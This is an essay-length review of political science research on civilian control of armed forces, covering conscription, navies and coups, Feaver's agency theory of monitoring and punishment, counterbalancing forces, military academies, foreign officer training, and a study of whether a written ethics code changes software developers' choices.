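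A difference of 3 points is large when the average risk is below 4 per cent. Choulis attributes it to the same social ties that Janowitz valued. Conscription makes the army familiar and popular, and it gives trade unions, business groups and others a way to reach the officers. If the elected government is weak, these groups may look to the army to get what they want. In Greece in 1909, middle-ranking officers worked with trade unions and the middle class to force reforms on a paralysed parliament. Conscripts do not plan coups, but they may do little to stop one. After the failed Turkish coup of 2016, the authorities arrested at least a thousand conscripts, most of whom said they had followed orders and believed they were on an exercise.

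The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Choulis could record only whether a country had conscription in a given year, because there are no good figures on how many conscripts served, and he did not measure contact between officers and interest groups. He also points to another explanation when he says that weak governments may introduce or extend conscription to appease their officers, who like large armies. An army strong enough to insist on conscription may also be strong enough to attempt a coup, in which case conscription would be a sign of coup risk rather than its cause.

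Ties between army and society can also spread influence from the army to society. Rotzer and Uzonyi find that revolutionary leaders are more likely than others to introduce conscription, partly because they want to teach the population their vision of the new state. One of their examples is Nazi Germany. But Vasquez and Powell (2021), in *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?*, argue that conscript armies represent wider social interests after a coup, and that their coups are more likely to lead to democracy than those of volunteer armies. That is somewhat encouraging for people living under a dictator, but it doesn't help an elected government keep its army out of politics.

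### Navies and the urban middle class

In *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago link larger navies to more coups. They argue that navies need technically skilled officers and therefore recruit more from educated urban families. In Greece in 1974, about 40 per cent of naval cadets came from Athens, compared with 13 per cent of army cadets. Only 15 per cent of naval cadets had fathers who were farmers, compared with about 39 per cent of army cadets. Naval bases are also mostly in or near coastal cities, while armies tend to train in the countryside. Naval officers are therefore likely to hear about it, and to sympathise, when the urban middle class wants a government gone.

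The test of this covered 4,408 country-years, mostly from 1971 to 2007, of which 170 had a coup attempt. The measure was the number of people in each country's navy divided by the number in its army. Going from no navy to a navy as large as the army raised the yearly probability of a coup attempt by 17 to 22 percentage points. Hardly any country comes near the upper end, so a smaller step is more informative. Going from the average of 12 sailors per 100 soldiers to 27 raised the probability by 1.1 points, which is noticeable against an average risk of just under 4 per cent. The link also depended on the capital having a substantial share of the country's urban population, as one would expect if the urban middle class matters.

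The 1973 coup in Chile shows how such an alliance might work. Admiral José Toribio Merino met members of the Christian Democratic Party, which had wide middle-class support and, by one account Böhmelt and colleagues cite, approved of a naval coup. Economists at the Catholic University prepared an alternative economic programme and also contacted the navy. On 9 September Merino sent a letter asking the heads of the army and air force to agree to the navy's plan. General Gustavo Leigh signed for the air force, and Pinochet signed for the army after some hesitation. The coup began before dawn two days later with a naval uprising in the port of Valparaíso.

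The data do not record who launched each coup, so they cannot show whether naval officers played this part elsewhere. The study reports an association and does not claim to establish a cause. A defender of Janowitz could also reply that these navies had ties to a comfortable part of society and too few to the rest. This is reasonable and supports recruiting officers more broadly, but it does less to explain the results for conscription, which draws on most of the male population. Even an army that mirrors its society will share its conflicts, and in a divided country an officer's neighbours may ask him to intervene.

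### Who joins, and what service does to them

The Ottoman sultan Abdul Hamid II kept his fleet in dock because he feared it would fire on the palace. He knew that many graduates of his military colleges had liberal leanings. The colleges may have made them liberal (socialisation), or liberal families may have been more likely to send their sons there (self-selection). A ruler who wanted more obedient officers would need to know which, because he could change the teaching in the first case and the entrance rules in the second.

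A survey that compares officers with civilians cannot separate the effect of who chooses to join from the effect of service, because it measures officers after both have shaped their views. Comparing new cadets with senior ones is little better, since cadets who disliked the place may have left. Researchers can question the same people before they enter and again years later, but people's views change in their twenties whether or not they join an army, so researchers also need a comparison group. Compulsory service removes the choice to join, but conscripts still differ in how they felt about army life beforehand. In a Turkish survey that Choulis cites, 53.1 per cent of conscripts wanted to re-enlist after their service, but a single survey cannot show how many of them had already liked the idea of army life.

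The cleanest way to test whether military service changes opinions is to use a draft lottery. Suppose a country calls up young men by drawing birthdays. Of the men whose birthdays are drawn, 60 per cent serve, while the rest fail the medical or avoid service in other ways. Of the men whose birthdays are not drawn, 10 per cent volunteer. Ten years later, 45 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second think the army should step in when politicians fail. Because chance alone decided who was in each group, the 5-point gap must come from the draw. If the draw affected opinions only by making more men serve, then a 50-point difference in service produced that gap. Dividing 5 by 50 gives an effect of 10 percentage points for men who served only because their birthday was drawn. Comparing everyone who served with everyone who did not would be misleading, because the volunteers may have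 admired the army from the start.

When a country abolishes conscription, researchers can make a similar comparison between men born just early enough to serve and men born just too late. In an article on long-run European opinion data for The Loop, a political science blog, Marco Giani (2022) warns that bringing back compulsory service would not restore young people's trust in institutions and could reduce it. Choulis and two co-authors found that Europeans trust their armed forces more in countries with conscription. Both findings may be true, and together they would worry anyone who hopes that service will strengthen young people's ties to civilian government.

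Researchers can use these designs to study conscripts, but coups and slow compliance mostly depend on career officers, and no country assigns officers' commissions by lottery. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly passed an academy's entrance examination with those who narrowly failed, but very few people in either group would become generals, and those who did would have been selected again through promotion. Anyone trying to tell whether an AI company makes its staff careful or merely hires careful people would face the same difficulty.

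In their navy study, Böhmelt and colleagues suggest that governments at risk of a coup should change how their navies recruit. But they attribute the unity that makes naval officers effective plotters to shared academy training and early technical postings. If the academies also shape officers' politics, farmers' sons recruited into the navy may come to think like the other officers.

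## The case for outside monitoring and punishment

Huntington and Janowitz expected officers to obey willingly, out of professional pride or because they shared civilian values. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver assumed that officers and civilians often want different things, and tried to explain why officers usually obey anyway. He adapted the theory of principals and agents, which economists apply to employers and employees, and called his version agency theory. His theory deals with everyday control over policy in countries where the army already accepts that it serves civilians.

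### Working and shirking

The theory treats civil-military relations as a game in three moves. Civilians first choose how closely to monitor the military, and the more burdensome monitoring is, the less of it they do. Officers then choose whether to work, which means doing what the civilians want, or to shirk. If the civilians discover shirking, they choose whether to punish it. The article *Agency Theory*, which considers whether Feaver's ideas suit African armies, points out that most economic models take punishment for granted. Feaver did not, because civilians may be unable or unwilling to punish people who have guns and public esteem. Officers consider the likelihood of punishment when they choose whether to shirk, so monitoring does little good if they expect the civilians to forgive any shirking they discover.

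A general who works eighteen hours a day on a campaign the president did not want is shirking in Feaver's sense. A general who carries out every order but arranges for the president to have only one real option is also shirking, because Feaver's test includes whether civilians make the key decisions in substance and whether they decide which matters to leave to the officers. He applied the test even where the officers know better, and wrote that the republic would be "better served even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking".

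Feaver supposed that officers care about three things besides their pay and careers: having policies that do not risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle, being left alone, and behaving honourably, which includes obeying civilians. Professional ethos is therefore one motive among several in his theory. *Principled Agents* (2017) develops this part of the theory and argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each interpret an ambiguous policy through their own culture, so the same instruction may lead them to behave differently.

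Because officers want to be left alone, civilians can reward good behaviour with looser supervision and punish bad behaviour with tighter supervision. Feaver read Huntington's bargain as an incentive of this kind, which works because civilians can withdraw it.

### A simplified rule for when an officer complies

A one-line rule captures the officer's choice, although it simplifies Feaver's theory a good deal. An officer complies when

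g − e < p × q × s

Here g is what he gains by shirking, e is the discomfort he feels about shirking because of his ethos, p is the chance that the civilians detect it, q is the chance that they punish it if they detect it, and s is the size of the penalty. The units are arbitrary.

Suppose g is 10, q is 0.4 and s is 40, and the officer has no ethos, so e is 0. If the civilians would catch him half the time, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40, or 8. This is less than the 10 he gains, so he shirks. If better monitoring means they would catch him 70 per cent of the time, the expected penalty rises to 11.2 and he complies. If he instead has an ethos, and the shame or lost self-respect from shirking is worth 3 to him, his net gain falls to 7. That is less than the original penalty of 8, so he complies even when p is only 0.5.

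Ethos and monitoring can therefore substitute for each other. With these numbers, civilians need to catch an officer without an ethos more than 62.5 per cent of the time, but an officer with an e of 3 only a little under 44 per cent of the time. If stronger disagreement with the policy raises g to 20, monitoring alone will not be enough, because even certain detection gives an expected penalty of only 16. The civilians would then have to make punishment more likely or more severe, or rely on an ethos worth more than 4.

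The rule also implies that detection achieves little without punishment. If q falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the original officer with no ethos shirks even when he is certain to be caught, because his expected penalty is only 8.

Officers have only a rough idea of p and q, and much depends on whether overseers can see enough to detect shirking. The rule also assumes that civilians can raise p without changing e, but close supervision may damage the ethos it is meant to supplement. Better detection may also change how officers try to get their way. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, proposed that as new technology lets civilians watch operations more closely, officers who see their autonomy disappearing will bargain tacitly over how many resources the president commits to a crisis.

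### How civilians kept control in the Cold War

Feaver tested his theory mainly on the United States, where civilians kept intruding into military matters during the Cold War, against Huntington's advice. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises Feaver's finding that the pattern was closer to what Huntington called subjective control. The civilians' preferences differed widely from the officers', but the officers mostly "worked", in Feaver's sense of doing what the civilians wanted.

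Feaver's explanation is that civilians could monitor officers closely with relatively little effort and that officers thought punishment fairly likely. He gave great weight to Truman's dismissal of MacArthur in 1951. Truman was unpopular and MacArthur was a war hero, so any officer could see that fame would not protect him. The dismissal raised q in the rule for a whole generation of officers.

In the 1990s, by this account, civilians still monitored closely, but officers shirked more, by dragging their feet and leaking to the press. Civilians and officers disagreed more about policy than before. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Colin Powell, who held the post when President Bill Clinton took office, was popular and politically skilled. Clinton had an awkward relationship with the armed forces, and few officers expected him to punish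 shirking.

This history is better evidence against Huntington than for Feaver. Owens adds that intrusive civilians can also win wars, citing Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* on Lincoln's and Franklin Roosevelt's extensive interference in military operations. But ethos could explain the officers' obedience just as well as fear does, and nobody can directly observe how likely they thought punishment was. A scholar who inferred their fear from their obedience would be reasoning circularly, as Huntington did with professionalism. MacArthur's dismissal avoids this problem because it came before most of the behaviour it is meant to explain, but one case is weak evidence for a claim about four decades.

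Scholars also disagree about the 1990s. In Hooker's account, the chiefs lost most of their arguments with Clinton and then carried out his decisions. Owens describes civilian monitoring in those years as intrusive but also says there was practically no oversight, which makes sense only if he means that civilians watched and did nothing. Whether shirking increased depends partly on whether leaks and hard-fought arguments count as shirking, and Feaver counted more of them than Hooker would.

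### The instruments

Civilian leaders can leave much of the monitoring to others. Journalists, think tanks, conscripts and rival services all watch the armed forces for their own reasons, and Feaver calls them "fire alarms". They cost a government little, but some have an interest in raising false alarms. In 1949 a Navy Department official wrote an anonymous paper alleging corruption in the Air Force's purchase of the B-36 bomber, which was competing for money with the Navy's plans. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated and found no evidence for the charges.

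Feaver calls checks that civilians start themselves "police patrols". They include audits, compulsory reports and legislative hearings. A hearing can bring out advice that the executive would rather keep private. In February 2003 a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation of Iraq would need. Shinseki said several hundred thousand, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders publicly rejected his estimate. The Senate learned something useful, but hearings also carry the risk Huntington saw in giving officers two masters, because a general who has lost an argument with the president can reopen it before a committee.

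An inspector general does this work permanently, with a staff of auditors and investigators inside the department. Congress created the post at the Defense Department in 1982, and the inspector reports to both Congress and the secretary. The secretary may halt an investigation on grounds of national security but must tell Congress. The inspector is well placed to check the generals but much less able to check the president, who may dismiss the inspector. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the thirty days' notice the law requires.

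Legislatures can also punish shirking by cutting the military's budget. This punishment is well suited to officers who exaggerate a threat to get more money, as they often do. But a cut weakens the country's defences and penalises units that did nothing wrong, so officers may reasonably doubt that a legislature will make a large one.

Civilians can deal with individual officers through their power to appoint and dismiss them. Choosing the right officer is hard, because every candidate for high command has reason to look cooperative, and Feaver thought it at least plausible that the temperament that wins battles also makes an officer hard to control. Dismissal is quick, and civilians can add to the penalty by making a disgraced officer retire at a lower rank on a smaller pension, though they do not always want to. In 2010, President Obama accepted General McChrystal's resignation after a magazine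 quoted the general's staff mocking senior officials. Obama still let him retire with four stars, although McChrystal had not held that rank for the usual three years.

The penalty can depend heavily on the politicians, as the cases of two naval officers in the early nineteenth century show. Commodore David Porter raided the town of Fajardo in Spanish Puerto Rico without orders, and the raid ended his career. In 1832 Captain John Downes went far beyond his orders and burned Kuala Batu in Sumatra, killing hundreds of people. According to *The American Civil-Military Relationship*, President Andrew Jackson criticised him only in private. The government knew what both men had done, so Downes's lighter treatment was not due to a failure of detection.

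Courts can impose the heaviest penalties. Military courts deal with most offences by soldiers, but they may be reluctant to try their own commanders. After Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, its highest military court delayed proceedings against the generals and admirals who had run the dictatorship. A civilian court took over the case and in 1985 sentenced two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison. As prosecutors moved on to lower ranks, officers rebelled in April 1987. Within two months Congress passed a law that protected most of them from prosecution on the ground that they had followed orders.

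Argentina's experience supports Feaver's warning that the power to punish soldiers depends on their willingness to accept punishment. He thought this might limit his theory to established democracies. *Agency Theory* disagrees and suggests that weak governments can draw on their neighbours' power. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. Regional bodies could also impose smaller penalties, such as expelling an army's officers from foreign staff colleges. The article admits that the African Union's action against Mauritania did not reverse the 2005 coup there. It argues more persuasively that a new democracy can start monitoring its officers at once, while teaching them a professional ethos may take many years.

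### How Congress avoided a Prussian general staff

Legislatures can also organise the high command so that no officer becomes too powerful to dismiss. The American Congress did this by repeatedly refusing to create a Prussian-style general staff. Prussia had reformed its army after Napoleon defeated it, concentrating war planning in one General Staff under one chief, with officers from a single war college. After Prussia beat Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, most major European armies copied the system.

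Congress had already rejected Emory Upton's version of a general staff when Elihu Root, the Secretary of War, tried again at the start of the twentieth century with the support of senior Army leaders. The General Staff Act of 1903 created a general staff but gave it little of the substance of one. The new staff supervised and coordinated under the secretary's authority but did not directly control supplies or troop movements, and by 1914 it had only 22 officers. After the Second World War, the War Department proposed one staff and one chief for all the armed forces. Congress instead passed the National Security Act of 1947 and amended it in 1949, dividing planning, advice and command among several bodies that come together only under the civilian Secretary of Defense. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* still bars the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, from operating as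 an "overall Armed Forces General Staff" and denies it executive authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff date this ban to 1947.

Devereaux thinks Congress got these laws right, although standard textbooks of American military history regard them as disappointing half-measures. His best evidence is the First World War. Ludendorff used his position on the General Staff to run Germany. In France, the army's general headquarters steadily widened its authority, and the government could hardly dismiss anyone there except its head, whom it generally had to remove by promoting him. Even in Britain, as long as Lloyd George could not remove Robertson, he could not sack Sir Douglas Haig, the commander in France, either.

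The comparison is stronger evidence for Congress's fear than for the success of its remedy. The United States fought in that war for only nineteen months, and its government never came under the strain that its allies' governments did. By the 1980s, many in Congress believed that the divided system made the services plan and fight together badly, so Congress strengthened the chairman in 1986. According to Feaver, the stronger chairman was one reason officers shirked in the 1990s.

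### Rival forces

Many of the rulers who cannot count on their army to accept punishment set up other armed forces to hold it in check, a practice called counterbalancing. They create a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia that reports to the ruler or to a civilian ministry, outside the army's chain of command, and station it near the buildings that coup plotters would need to seize.

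De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep a rival armed force alongside the army. She combined statistics on many countries with case studies of sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. A rival force might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since its commanders rarely meet the army's, or it might fight back because its members expect a new regime to demote or disband them. The case studies gave much more support to the second explanation.

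But De Bruin did not find that counterbalancing goes with fewer coup attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. She attributes this to the army's resentment at losing money and status to a rival. She developed the argument in a 2020 book, using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she acknowledges in the book that leaders who already fear a coup may be more likely both to create a new force and to face an attempt, and that she could not show from the data that the new force was the cause.

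Her results also depend on the kind of force. New popular militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Not every case fits this pattern. In Ghana, a presidential guard preceded the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah.

Rival armed forces may reduce successful coups only slightly if they make attempts more frequent as well as less likely to succeed. In an invented example, a country has four coup attempts in a century and half succeed. If rival forces raise the number of attempts to six and cut the success rate to 30 per cent, the expected number of successful coups falls only from two to 1.8. The country also has more failed attempts, and De Bruin finds that an attempt is more likely to turn into civil war when an armed rival is present. The Dominican Republic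 had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 escalated into civil war.

Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, reached nearly the opposite result to De Bruin, who found an effect on whether coups succeed but no drop in attempts. Using data for 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster found that dividing the armed forces lowers the risk of a coup attempt until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk may rise again. They found no such pattern for whether attempts succeed. The two studies cover different periods and use different measures. De Bruin looked for forces outside the army's command, while Böhmelt and Pilster looked at the balance of strength between organisations. The economist Jerg Gutmann, whose own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups,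 wanted De Bruin to show how her results on success change with other measures. Until someone does this, it is safer to conclude that rival forces change a ruler's risks than that they reduce them.

Counterbalancing can also make an army worse at fighting. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that measures against coups harm soldiers' leadership and initiative and the coordination between units, and that a country is at a disadvantage in battle when it takes more of these measures than its opponent. Keeping units apart to prevent plots also stops them from learning to fight together. De Bruin accepts that the harm is real and cites Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army*, a study of how authoritarian armies perform in battle.

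### What Feaver reconsidered

De Bruin limited her book to countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview from November 2020, she said she did not expect the American military to help President Trump stay in office after his election defeat, mainly because it had internalised the norm against interfering in politics so directly.

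Feaver has also come to put more weight on norms, a lesson his 2025 reassessment draws from thirty years of American civil-military relations. This is consistent with agency theory, which always allowed for honour. But norms affect q as well as e in the compliance rule. A president will punish a popular general only if the public and other politicians agree that civilians are entitled to do so, and the punishment works only if the general's colleagues accept it. Trust matters most where p is close to zero, as when a general privately and slightly distorts a casualty estimate that no civilian in the room can check.

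## Whether teaching professional norms makes officers obey

When no civilian can check a general's casualty estimate, whether he distorts it depends largely on whether he thinks doing so is wrong. His discomfort at distorting it is the e in the compliance rule, and any government would like to raise it by teaching. Huntington predicted that professional schooling would keep officers out of politics, while S. E. Finer thought it could also give them reasons to intervene. Researchers have tested the effect of schooling by comparing countries that school their officers differently and by asking individuals what they would do.

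### Military academies

Studying military academies is one way to test Huntington's claim without the circularity in his definition. *Pitfalls of Professionalism?* (Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, 2019) tested whether countries with academies have more coup attempts. It counted any state-run military school whose cadets graduate as officers, and left out the war colleges that officers attend mid-career.

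They expected academies to raise the risk of a coup in two ways. Cadets absorb shared beliefs about what the army is for, which a government may violate. Turkey's academy taught Atatürk's principles, including secularism, and officers invoked them to justify the coups of 1960, 1971 and 1980. Cadets also form friendships that later help plotters with their hardest problem, deciding whom to approach. An officer who hears of a plot from a near-stranger has good reason to report it. In Thailand, the core of the group behind the 1981 coup came from a single academy class, and officers from the academy's Class 5 led the coup of 1991. Friendships also matter once a coup has begun, because each unit has to guess what the others will do. A Lebanese officer, recalling how his army split in 1989, said that "officers who graduate the same year cannot shoot at each other".

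The data run from 1950 to 2004. Coup attempts occurred in 4.8 per cent of 7,909 country-years, though the figures on academies cover only 5,088 of these. The yearly probability of a coup attempt was about 1.8 percentage points higher in countries with an academy than in those without. The three main models gave estimates between 1.5 and 2.3 points, and the fuller ones controlled for income, growth, unrest, regime type, and the size and funding of the army. The link also held when the models used whether a country had an academy up to twenty years earlier, and it was generally stronger over the longer gaps. This fits the paper's explanation, since a new graduate needs ten to fifteen years to reach a rank from which he can organise a coup.

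The study cannot show who attended the academies or what they learned there. Strong armies are also more likely to have academies. Nearly half the countries had one for the whole period, so much of the comparison is between countries that differ in other ways. The controls for army size and spending partly address these problems, and Böhmelt and colleagues report that further checks support their result.

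They conclude that the danger lies mainly in countries that are not democracies, and that Sandhurst, Saint-Cyr and West Point are unlikely to threaten their own governments. The statistics do not establish this, though few people would doubt it of West Point. When they analysed each kind of regime separately, they found that an academy multiplied the odds of a coup attempt by about 2.2 in autocracies, 1.7 in part-democratic regimes and 2.4 in democracies. The figure for democracies rests on only 32 coup attempts, so it is compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds to a more than sevenfold rise. A direct test found no significant difference between the regimes. Academies may be harmless in democracies, but this evidence can't confirm it. Huntington's theory would lead one to expect fewer coups where there are academies, and the analysis did not find that in any kind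 of regime.

### American training for foreign officers

The existence of a military academy is weak evidence that its teachers mention civilian control. The International Military Education and Training programme, through which the United States pays to train other countries' officers, does include civilian control and human rights in its curriculum. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, used data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that more training was associated with more coups. Of the countries that received no training in a given year, 2.7 per cent had a military-backed coup attempt in the next, compared with 5.3 per cent of those that received some. Training was still associated with roughly double the risk after adjustment for other differences between countries. Savage, in *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, describes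 this as a rise from 1 to 2 per cent a year in the average case.

They explain the link by the skills and contacts that training gives officers. A ruler who receives weapons or cash from abroad can spend the money he saves on a presidential guard, but he can't transfer an officer's skills and contacts to anyone else. Consistent with this explanation, they found no similar link between other American military aid and coups, or between training and coups in which the army took no part.

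In *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017), Savage and Caverley add that foreign officers most readily absorb the norm they already like, that their profession has an identity separate from the government's. Their cases suggest that prestige and trust matter too. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had trained at length in the United States. Being a popular English teacher at his base helped him take charge of a mutiny there, and afterwards he wore the insignia of the US Marine Corps. The officers who seized power in Guinea in 2008 had trained in Germany and spoke German to one another to keep their plans secret.

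*Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, a doctoral dissertation, used updated data for 1991 to 2012 and found no relationship between the American programme and coup attempts. Its author warns against pooling the Cold War with later years, but Savage and Caverley say that they found the effect in both periods, so the end of the Cold War cannot fully explain the different results. The dissertation's conclusion that there is no relationship at all is too strong, because coups are so rare that a study of 22 years could miss a real effect. The dissertation also examines Jordan, which has gone half a century without a coup attempt despite many of the usual risk factors and a great deal of foreign training for its officers. The author credits the way the Royal Court manages competing interests. A ruler can therefore survive while his army receives extensive foreign training,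 though other rulers may lack the Court's skill.

Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, object that Savage and Caverley covered only two of some 34 American training programmes. Using wider data, they found no relationship between training and coups, even for the programmes most similar to the one Savage and Caverley mainly studied. They also cite a dissertation by Renanah Joyce, which found that American training in Africa had on average reduced the military's involvement in politics and its human rights abuses. Experts therefore disagree about whether training helps, harms or has no effect.

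### Why trained countries may differ from the rest

Much of this disagreement arises because nobody assigns training to countries at random. Suppose that 40 of 100 countries are fragile, with a 4 per cent risk of a coup attempt each year, and 60 are stable, with a 1 per cent risk. A donor who wants to improve relations between armies and governments trains officers from 32 of the fragile countries and 18 of the stable ones. If the training has no effect, the trained countries will still have an average risk of 2.9 per cent, and the others 1.5 per cent. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that training nearly doubles the risk.

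Researchers can remove this error if they can measure fragility and compare equally fragile countries. Savage and Caverley adjusted for income, growth, civil war, the time since the last coup and many other factors. They also argue that selection should work in the opposite direction, because a recent coup is the best predictor of another and American policy is to cut training after one. This answer is good but incomplete, because a country can be fragile without having had a recent coup, and officials in Washington may see the danger in reports that no dataset includes. Seymour and McLauchlin say that training tends to go to coup-prone countries because it is supposed to improve civil-military relations. If they are right, the bias could also hide a benefit. If training lowered the risk of a coup in fragile countries from 4 to 3 per cent, they would still look worse than the stable ones.

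Officers who receive training also differ from those who don't. The United States largely lets foreign governments pick the trainees, and they have reason to send promising people. Between 1999 and 2016 its programmes involved 2.4 million trainees, and in many armies a foreign course is a normal step in a successful career. Colonel Assimi Goïta, who took power in Mali in 2020, had reportedly trained with American special forces for years and attended an 18-day seminar in Florida. He also commanded an elite unit, and commanders of such units are well placed to lead coups regardless of where they trained.

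Romero and Martin, in *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, tried to avoid these problems by comparing commanders. They studied graduates of the School of the Americas, a US school that trained close to 2,000 Latin American military personnel a year for four decades, and used variation in commanders' assignments that they treat as nearly random. Commanders who had attended the school eroded democratic institutions and carried out more operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, but did no better against armed groups. The school's manuals did not tell them to target civilians. This design is stronger than a comparison of countries, but if harsher officers were more likely to attend the school, even random postings would not remove that difference.

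### Liberian soldiers and two norms that conflict

Comparisons between countries cannot show whether the trainees believed what they were taught. They may have ignored the lesson about civilian control, or they may have accepted it and found that it did not tell them what to do when they had to decide. By April 1979 the United States had been training Liberian soldiers for 18 years, and had taught them both to obey civilians and to respect human rights. That month President William Tolbert ordered soldiers to fire on a crowd protesting a planned rise in the price of rice. They obeyed, and more than 40 protesters died in the chaos. The order caused deep resentment in the army and contributed to the coup that overthrew Tolbert a year later.

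After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States built a new army there, and its instructors strongly emphasised both human rights and civilian control. Joyce (2022), in *Soldiers' Dilemma*, surveyed these soldiers and included an experiment in which they heard about a political leader who orders the army to put down protests by force. She then measured how far they would put human rights ahead of civilian control, how strongly they supported democratic norms, and how much they cared about the army's cohesion. American policy assumes that soldiers in this position will disobey the order and protect the people, but Joyce expected them to fall back on loyalty to one another.

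Her results mostly support her argument. Soldiers who heard the scenario were less willing to choose between the two norms and more concerned with holding the army together. The change was greatest among those with the most American training. Among soldiers who had not heard the scenario, those with the most American training expressed the strongest support for both norms, so the training had apparently changed what they believed. A government that questioned its officers without such a scenario would see their support for the norms but miss their reluctance to choose between them.

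Joyce's explanation is that when norms conflict, soldiers stop taking them for granted and start to weigh the consequences. An officer may ruin his reputation by shooting protesters or end his career by refusing. If some soldiers obey and others refuse, they may shoot at one another. Staying united avoids that danger, whether the army obeys or refuses. Liberians had particular reason to think like this after years of civil war. When Joyce asked what the army's motto, "A Force for Good", meant to them, one answer was "A force that can't ever be factionalized."

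The instructors had not prepared them well for the choice. Senior Liberian officers told Joyce that the Americans had taught them to be "very bold" in telling a president what the army could not do. But American officers admitted privately that they try to avoid the subject, and a Defense Department official said advice on illegal orders amounted to "54 different answers". The teams that teach civilian control are often separate from those that teach human rights.

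The experiment is good evidence that the scenario changed the soldiers' answers, because Joyce controlled who heard it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of American training, which she did not assign. Soldiers with more training may have been longer-serving or more ambitious, and so more attached to the army. The experiment also covered only one small army with an unusual history, and Joyce measured attitudes without predicting what the soldiers would do in a real riot. The same caution applies to Risa Brooks, Michael Robinson and Heidi Urben's survey of West Point cadets. A cadet is partway through her professional education and has probably never had to choose between a minister's order and the interests of her regiment.

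### Software developers and a written code

Many professions try to teach norms with less effort, by giving members a code to read. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half were told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then said how they would act in 11 situations adapted from an online forum for programmers, an earlier study and recent scandals.

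The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and cut the car's pollution only during the test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Nearly all the professionals had agreed that ethical behaviour is definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

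This result does not prove that codes are useless. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general appeal. Reading a page or two once is very little teaching compared with four years at an academy. A code in use at a workplace also gives an employee something to cite when she refuses her manager. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code.

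One unplanned result is more encouraging. When the researchers asked the students whether they had recognised any news stories, nineteen mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of those nineteen would write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to. This could be self-selection again, since students who follow such news may already have been more scrupulous. But it is plausible that people learn more from a case in which engineers like them did harm than from a list of principles. Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities.

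### Skill, cohesion and obedience

Military education teaches several things at once, and they may affect obedience differently. Skill is the easiest to teach and measure, but an officer can use it for or against his government, and the kind of skill seems to matter. *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (Scharpf and Savage, 2025) compares courses at the School of the Americas by subject, using records of 22,000 course attendances. Counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while training in conventional warfare stabilised civilian control. Scharpf and Savage argue that officers gain political influence when their training is directed at threats inside their own country. This may help explain why studies that count every trainee alike disagree so much. It also suggests that Huntington was partly right, since he wanted officers absorbed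 in fighting foreign armies, although he expected professionalism in general to produce that focus.

Cohesion is harder to do without, because soldiers who do not trust one another fight badly. But it also makes them loyal to their comrades, and how they act on that loyalty depends on what the group wants. *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities* uses archives and a representative survey of veterans to study American soldiers in Vietnam who mutilated the enemy, which military policy forbade. They did so mainly for revenge, and the desire for revenge was stronger where soldiers were closest to one another. Mutilation became a habit of the whole unit where friendships were strong and discipline was weak. Cohesion poses a similar problem among officers when classmates trust one another enough to plot a coup.

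Obedience to civilians must therefore be taught in its own right, as S. E. Finer concluded from the Curragh incident. The Liberian results suggest that soldiers who are told to obey the government and protect the people also need to work out beforehand what to do when an order brings these duties into conflict, and how to refuse an unlawful order without splitting the army. No study covered here has tested whether such teaching works, and the results for academies and foreign courses give little reason to assume that existing lessons do.

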